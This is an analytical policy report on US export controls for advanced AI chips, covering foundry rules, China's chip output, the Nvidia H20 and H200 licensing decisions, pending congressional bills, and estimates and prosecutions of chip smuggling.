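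The January 2025 rule therefore starts with the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or uses transistors that are not flat, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test chips. Unless a company can rebut the presumption, it must follow the licence requirements for advanced AI chips.

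In its original form, the rule gave them three ways to do so:

- The designer has approved or authorised status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the number by multiplying the area of each chip by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. For example, a 250-square-millimetre chip made on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre would count as 25 billion. A package with two such chips would count as 50 billion, which is over the limit, so the foundry could not use this route.

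Approved designers have passed a review by several US agencies. The initial list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, and the list of approved packagers had 24. The reviewers consider a company's ownership, compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country are not eligible, because BIS believes they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

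Authorised status is a lighter, temporary alternative for companies that BIS has not yet reviewed. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly US export-control partners, and it must have no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country. It must also give the foundry information about itself. The foundry completes a know-your-customer form and sends BIS a quarterly report that includes the chips' names and quantities. One warning sign on the form is a freight company listed as the final destination.

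BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, while many more designers order from them. This fits the theory of gatekeepers, and the list of approved designers also corrects a weakness of foundries as gatekeepers. TSMC does not have to determine by itself whether every customer is honest, because the government has already examined the largest ones.

The reviews took longer than planned. Designers originally had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 or lose their authorised status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a designer remains authorised for only 180 days from the day it applies. The agency expected the extension to produce about 20 more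 approved designers.

### What changed in November 2026

For many foreign designers, the November 2026 rule removed the two routes that depend on counting transistors. According to National Law Review, the change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the roughly 40 countries already subject to a chip licence requirement or one of the five that the rule added. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status. A company based in China cannot obtain either status under the January 2025 criteria, so a foundry apparently cannot rebut the presumption for a Chinese customer and would have to apply for a licence, even for a phone processor.

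BIS also began to require a licence for controlled data-centre chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the foundry or packager sends them. The most prominent US partner affected is Israel, which has many chip designers. Holland & Knight point out that Israel belongs to neither of the country groups that qualify for authorised status. An Israeli company that designs advanced AI chips therefore faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. It can apply for approval, but while it waits it lacks the 180 days of temporary cover that a Taiwanese or German competitor has. The rule applies according to where a company is headquartered, so the Israeli design offices of American groups should be less affected.

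The first reported effects went well beyond AI chips. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a pause that began within days of the rule taking effect on 19 November. Nikkei Asia first reported the pause, and its source said the rule affected processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. Manufacturers have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years, and many ordinary consumer products contain chips made this way. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) adds that some of the delayed shipments were for designers outside China and that TSMC had not confirmed the pause.

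If the report is accurate, a foundry control can take effect quickly, but this one does a poor job of separating AI chips from others. The presumption is hard to evade because it depends on the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. But this also makes it cover a great many harmless chips, which the foundry must clear one customer at a time.

These duties do not affect a factory in China that already has its tools and is willing to break US rules. SMIC can make chips for Huawei regardless of what TSMC does. If foundry controls succeed, China's AI chip supply will therefore depend more on SMIC's equipment and on memory.

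### How many AI chips can China make?

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely, and the best-known ones date from 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Bloomberg also gave a separate figure of up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into Huawei's AI chips. That same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

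These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Each 910C contains two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Its output depends on whichever component runs out first:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

With 1.6 million working dies, Huawei would have enough processors for 800,000 chips, but 2 million memory stacks from CXMT would be enough for only 250,000. Memory would limit output, so a better yield at SMIC would not increase it. If Huawei also had 3 million imported stacks in storage, it could finish 625,000 chips, close to the 600,000 it reportedly planned. The calculation ignores chips that fail during packaging.

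Much of the disagreement about 2026 thus stems from inventories that Huawei does not disclose. SemiAnalysis believed that China had stockpiled enough foreign HBM for well over a million 910Cs but was using it up quickly. Huawei also had processor dies that TSMC had made before the diversion was discovered. Estimates that include these stocks show how many chips Huawei can sell in a given year, while those that exclude them are closer to what Chinese factories can sustain.

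Estimates also make different assumptions about SMIC's yield, which it does not publish, and about how it divides its advanced capacity between AI chips and phone processors. Most cover only Huawei's chips, not those of other designers such as Cambricon. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use HBM of its own design. If it can make this memory in quantity, forecasts based on CXMT alone are too low.

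A plausible range for Huawei in 2026 is therefore about 250,000 to 800,000 910C chips. The lower figure assumes that only CXMT's memory is available, and the upper one assumes that memory is not a constraint. Both are estimates, not counts of chips delivered. Memory looks like the tightest limit in the short term if the stockpile is running down. Tools and yield matter more over several years, because they determine how far SMIC can expand and how quickly CXMT can increase HBM production.

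Chip counts also overstate Huawei's gains. The 910C is rated at roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four-fifths of the rating of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. By this test, the controls have kept China's output well below what it would be with unrestricted tools and memory. It is uncertain how much of the shortfall they caused, because SMIC was already behind TSMC before 2022.

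### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Stockpiling protects a factory against a ban on new machines, but the machines still need maintenance, software updates and spare parts. US companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, even for machines that their governments would no longer let them sell.

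Restricting servicing could work faster than restricting sales. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, whereas the stockpiled machines cover three years of expansion. The estimate is untested. Critics of a servicing ban argue that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them. A ban would give them a strong reason to try, and even an imperfect repair might keep a machine in use for less demanding chip layers.

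The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write tool controls into US law and press allies to adopt them. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, that month's version would have banned exports of immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV equipment, to any buyer in China. It would also have created a presumption against licences for equipment, parts and servicing at all facilities of five named companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Legislators had already dropped a national ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures.

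Under the existing Entity List, officials must decide case by case which of a company's affiliates to cover, and they may approve licences. The April version would have covered new subsidiaries automatically. It would also have stopped a president from relaxing the controls without Congress, which matters because the executive branch has changed the chip rules repeatedly since 2022.

The provision on allies would give US agencies 60 days to identify the relevant equipment and factories, and the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers. If the talks failed, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rules to the allies' machines. In practice, this would end the exemption that BIS gave the allies in December 2024.

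The Dutch government calls this unacceptable and wants to decide on export licences itself, case by case. It also fears the law would speed up China's efforts to develop its own tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market anyway. If he is right, ASML would lose the Chinese market with or without the law, and the dispute is mainly about how much China can produce in the meantime.

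Even if the United States had jurisdiction over ASML's sales, the company might be unable to obey both the American and Chinese governments. The United States could threaten ASML's access to American components and customers, which gives the company a strong reason to comply. But foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties under decrees China adopted in 2026, according to IO+.

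By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill but had not released the final text. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text kept the period for talks with allies, followed by an instruction to impose the controls abroad. They also said that, as a concession to toolmakers, it replaced the outright ban on servicing restricted machines in earlier drafts with a requirement that ASML and others get American permission. If officials granted that permission routinely, the 300 or so machines in China would keep running much as before.

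## What happens when a rule is written around a chip's specifications?

Chinese companies can also get AI chips by buying American ones that fall within BIS's limits. These limits are published numbers, so a designer can build a chip to fit just under them. Nvidia has done this under two successive rules since 2022, and both times the US government later extended the controls to the new products.

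### The A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip bound for China needed a licence if it both reached 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters for training because developers split a large model among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend more time waiting.

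Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip at the time, only just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processor but a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800, a version of the H100 for China with its bandwidth cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia didn't need to lower TPP because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

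The slower connections made training harder but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to manage communication, and still produced a model that competed with leading American ones.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the entry for AI chips on its control list. It removed the bandwidth condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a second measure:

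performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the main control if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this density limit, a company could combine many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needs more than 270 square millimetres of silicon to stay below the limit. A wafer holds fewer large chips than small ones, so each unit of computing power costs more.

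BIS also created a lower band for data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller could ship these to China without a licence only after notifying BIS, which could then require a licence application.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the lower band. Nvidia used the same silicon as in the H100 but disabled much of the processor. The disabled parts still counted towards the chip's area, which reduced its density. Because BIS had dropped the bandwidth condition, the H20 could also have the full bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia had reduced in the H800.

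The chip values below come from the manufacturers' specifications for server versions, and the densities from published chip areas.

| Rule or chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022:** licence for China if both limits met | 4,800 or more | no limit | 600 or more | no limit |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
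| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| **October 2023:** main control, first route | 4,800 or more | any | no limit | no limit |
| **October 2023:** main control, second route | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | no limit | no limit |
| **October 2023:** advance notice, first route | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | no limit | no limit |
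| **October 2023:** advance notice, second route | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | no limit | no limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| **January 2026:** case-by-case review if both limits met | under 21,000 | no limit | no limit | under 6,500 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | not used | 900 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | not used | 1,800 | 8,000 |

### Why memory bandwidth mattered

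The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it reads from memory about 19% faster. Memory speed is the tighter limit for much of the work of running a language model.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs about two operations per weight. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each takes up one byte, for a total of 70 gigabytes. The model fits on either chip, since the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H20 has 96. With a single user, memory sets this upper limit on speed:

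tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57

The H20 is faster here even though Nvidia disabled much of its processor. Each second it can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations, enough for about 2,100 tokens, so most of its remaining arithmetic capacity goes unused.

The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. In this simplified model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. The H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users, but at full load the H100 produces almost seven times as many tokens. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also store and reread what each user has written.

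Training on existing text requires far more arithmetic for each weight the chip reads than running a model does, so a developer would need about seven H20s to match one H100. But developers also train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and learns from those that score well, and fast memory helps it generate them. The 2023 limits therefore constrained training on existing text, the dominant kind at the time, more effectively than they constrained running models or this newer kind of training.

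### The H20 under licence

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without first publishing a rule, but this one still came about eighteen months after the 2023 revision. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, before the requirement took effect, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments.

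The government then changed course, and Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant licences. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China. The agreement dates from August 2025, and Nvidia told investors later that month that no regulation required the payment. The H20 had the same specifications in August as in April, so a change in the chip cannot explain the change in policy.

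By November 2026, Nvidia could sell the H20 to vetted Chinese companies on much the same terms as the more powerful H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200, which was not scaled down for the Chinese market, matches the H100's arithmetic speed, has faster memory and has a TPP more than three times the 2023 limit. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule the following month.

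Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. BIS set the TPP limit just above that of the MI325X, which is about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from other countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. An applicant for a licence must also meet several conditions:

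- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any American customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips. They must also not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise have served American users.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total for the same model shipped for use in the United States since its launch.
- **Customers.** The buyer must not be a military user or on the Entity List. It must explain its know-your-customer checks and its physical security, and the applicant must list certain remote users. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS permission.
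- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment in the United States.

If American customers had received 800,000 chips of one model, for example, exporters could send up to 400,000 to China. The volume condition also makes it harder to design a chip around the rule. A chip with half the processing power and memory bandwidth of a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000, both within the limits. But if Nvidia sold it only in China, US shipments would be zero, so no exports would be permitted. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

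Some of these conditions are easier to verify than others. A laboratory can measure memory bandwidth, and BIS can compare sales figures. But to check for diverted foundry capacity, BIS must estimate what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. The checks on remote users depend largely on information from the Chinese buyer, whose premises US officials cannot freely inspect.

Trump also said the United States would receive 25% of the money from H200 sales. The published rule doesn't require this payment, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says the government collects a 25% tariff on eligible chips imported into the United States before shipment to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the rule requires them to be tested in and exported from US territory, so they have to pass through American customs.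 The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

### What BIS licensed and Nvidia sold

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) describes the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026. BIS let Nvidia sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and let AMD sell similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy almost 100,000 from the two suppliers combined.

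The approvals were large enough to offset much of the effect of the controls on chipmaking. An H200 does about a quarter more arithmetic per second than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and even the high estimate for Huawei's 2026 output was 800,000 chips. So the approved American chips would have provided more computing power than all the chips Huawei could make that year. If the 50% condition applied to all of the approved chips, American customers must have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models.

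However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. It also reports that Alibaba and Tencent are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself bar a chip sale, but the companies' inclusion raises doubts about how strictly BIS applied the condition on military users.

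Nvidia did later sell some chips to China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its sales of licensed Hopper-generation chips there were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not give a separate one for the H200.

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. If the $2.4 billion had paid for the whole stock, each chip would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200's usual price, so most of the stored chips cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

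On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no further sales of them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. China's import restrictions or pressure in Washington may have caused it. BIS had not withdrawn its case-by-case policy, so the January rule still allowed the trade when it stopped.

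### The GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Members of Congress have tried to limit the executive branch's freedom to approve such sales. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American companies before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support.

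Some of the bill's substance survived in the January 2026 rule. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) relays Banks's account that the rule adopted the bill's core principles. The rule's supply conditions do resemble the bill, although BIS can repeal a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict which chips may be sold to countries of concern. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would require a licence to export chips above one performance threshold and ban exports of chips above a higher one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had wanted to ban the H200 as well, but he supported the bill because it would stop sales of Blackwell chips and delay sales of the H200.

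For chips that could still receive a licence, the House bill would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed approval and block it by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this with the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. However, Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The review would therefore give legislators information and time to object, but they would rarely be able to block a licence.

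David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that the bill would weaken the president's position with China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, argued that it would start to turn Congress into a regulator, a job he thinks it does badly. He wanted legislators to review applications at the start of the process so that the reviews would not delay production.

The bill also relies on chip specifications. The Senate text includes chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, while the House version excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. An amendment that Mast filed with the House Rules Committee in June would also exclude central processors. An exclusion based on marketing protects gaming hardware, but it makes coverage depend on how the seller describes a chip as well as what the chip can do.

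Banks got the AI Overwatch Act included in the Senate's defence bill in July 2026. The House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Kasanmascheff (2026) notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version had no comparable chip provisions, so whether the Senate's provisions stayed in depended on negotiations over a joint text.

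On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed little. The White House usually seeks its final changes at this stage, so the bill had got past the point where the GAIN AI Act failed a year earlier.

**As of 4 December 2026, however, the AI Overwatch Act was not law.** Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military funding.

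Accounts also differ on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. Meeks said the House committee's bill would impose it for at least two years. Banks's July version specified 18 months, and Eastland reported at least 18 months in December. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make the ban permanent. The bill also contains provisions on rented chips.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case decisions?

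A fixed numerical limit is easy to apply. An exporter can calculate TPP from a data sheet, and an official should get the same answer. Clear limits also help companies that cannot afford specialist lawyers. When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent warned that smaller businesses would either break complicated rules unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only experts could understand the rule, but simplified the limits.

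The same clarity helps a company design around the rule, as Nvidia's chips for China show. But a redesigned chip does not always defeat a limit's purpose. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed for ordinary AI work, so the 2022 rule achieved little against it. The H20, designed around the 2023 rule, lost 85% of that speed, which made it a poor chip for large training runs. That rule's weakness was that it did not limit memory bandwidth. BIS could have covered the H20 from the start by limiting chips with either high TPP or fast memory, although it would then have had to exempt more harmless products.

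Officials who decide case by case can consider all of a chip's features, the buyer and the quantity. They can also respond to a product that nobody foresaw, as they did with the April 2025 notice. But the H20's treatment changed twice within about four months, and Huang lobbied for months before the government opened sales of the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 decision by arguing that controls should change with technology and that supervised sales would strengthen the American industry. That is a reasonable argument for revising a limit, but it does not explain why the government should receive a share of the money from the sales, which gives it a financial interest in approving exports it regulates for security reasons.

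Outsiders can rarely check whether such decisions are consistent. BIS told commenters in 2023 that the law generally requires it to keep licensing information confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. The public learned who had received approvals only because a committee chairman used his own legal authority to release the records, six months after the period they cover.

Companies can still lobby over fixed limits, by trying to influence the number or, as with the GAIN AI Act, to keep a provision out of the law. But they have to do so before a limit applies to everyone, and legislators and competitors can see the result. Case-by-case review gives a company another chance to lobby with every application. The record therefore supports fixed limits for the most powerful chips, with a power to add new products quickly by notice. For chips below those limits, a cap tied to domestic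 sales has an advantage over another performance threshold, because a manufacturer cannot meet it by disabling part of a processor.

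## Why do controlled chips still reach barred buyers?

A performance limit or a licence condition works only if the seller knows who will receive a chip and declares it truthfully. Nvidia knows which server makers buy its AI chips, but it knows less about who has the servers each time a distributor or reseller passes them on.

### How control weakens after the first sale

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that a buyer can set up a front company within days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to uncover what it did. By then the company may have closed, and adding it to the Entity List does not restrict its successor. In the working paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they also argue that the law gives sellers little reason to look closely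 at buyers. Prosecutors can convict an exporter only of a wilful violation. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller that asks few questions may therefore run less legal risk than one that finds a warning sign and ships anyway. Nvidia replies that illicit trade would burden its business, and widespread smuggling could lead BIS to close more markets to it.

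National borders make enforcement harder still. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could receive servers from the United States without a licence, while a buyer in China needed one. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he exploited this difference, selling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China while telling manufacturers that it was for users in Malaysia and Singapore. No court has ruled on the charges. In such a scheme, the first shipment looks lawful on paper, and the second takes place where American officers cannot search a warehouse or arrest anyone.

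Other governments enforce their own laws, which may not forbid the shipment itself. Singapore, for example, arrested three people in early 2025 on allegations that they misrepresented where servers worth $390 million would go. China does not prohibit the resale of chips subject to US export controls. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement also limit what BIS can investigate there.

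Resale prices give smugglers a reason to take the risk. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts resale prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Profits vary. One broker in its database reportedly sold $180 million of servers for $230 million, a gain of 28%, while another sold about $50 million of servers for $103 million. Grunewald and Fist collected reports from 2024 suggesting that some smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States.

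### Estimates of the volume

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips entered China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

The main route runs through many small sellers, and its volume is the number of sellers multiplied by what each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in China, and Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese marketplaces produced 132 listings for controlled chips. They allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric mean of each range, a suitable midpoint for ranges this wide, is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

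75 × 130 × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year

Combining the low ends of both ranges gives about 7,800 chips, and combining the high ends gives 1.8 million. In the other route, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts. Each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year directly from server makers or chipmakers and sends 40 to 99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. They then repeatedly drew random values for each quantity to get a distribution.

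The inputs are weak because some listings are probably fake or duplicates, and the Journal's reporters had direct contact with only 25 of the distributors. Journalists are also more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, and Grunewald and Fist concede that they modelled how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. But a marketplace search would miss sellers who deal privately with a few large customers. If Grunewald and Fist's distribution is right, smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

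Epoch AI's later estimate covers everything up to the end of 2025. It is expressed in H100-equivalents, which count a more powerful chip as several H100s. Epoch's median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power, and its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference from the CNAS total comes mostly from the longer period and the newer chips. Counted as chips, the estimates are fairly close:

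| Estimate | Year | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both later estimates build on the CNAS model. Epoch also makes a second, more original calculation that starts from chips leaving the lawful trade. It adds up indictments and press investigations, which together allege the loss of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. About 90% of that total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. The evidence on Megaspeed is a Bloomberg report that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia had located about 86,000, so Epoch allows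 for anywhere from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters even more. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80% of diverted chips have been detected (a footnote gives 10 to 60%), with a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100,000 chips in known cases, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

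Customs records offer a check that does not depend on counting sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the average price per chip in Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. But two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and not every server contains a controlled chip.

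Records of individual shipments show much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China over three years. That is a minimum, since C4ADS counted only records that named a restricted chip. Nvidia doubts that smuggling can work on a large scale. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled parts and that Nvidia does not repair restricted products, according to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. These obstacles would make smuggled chips less valuable, but the cases prosecutors have brought since then suggest that buyers were still willing to pay for them in quantity. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips over two years, but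 it does not show whether the total was nearer 200,000 or a million.

### Where the checks failed

Operation Gatekeeper, a US government investigation announced in December 2025, involved a purchase inside the United States. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The local news site Covering Katy reports that prosecutors estimated about $50 million of these chips reached China.

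Their supplier was in North Carolina, and a sale from there to a company in Texas is not an export. The chips needed a licence only when they left the country, and by then enforcement depended on shipping papers that Hsu and others had falsified. The department also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with related conspiracies. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries told sellers the chips were for American customers or for countries where no licence was necessary. Those charges are allegations. In this case the government could at least reach the people, warehouses and bank accounts involved, and it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

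The Super Micro case concerns checks made abroad after delivery. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* explains that the $2.5 billion usually cited is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment specifies about $510 million of servers that went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the company's orders ended up there.

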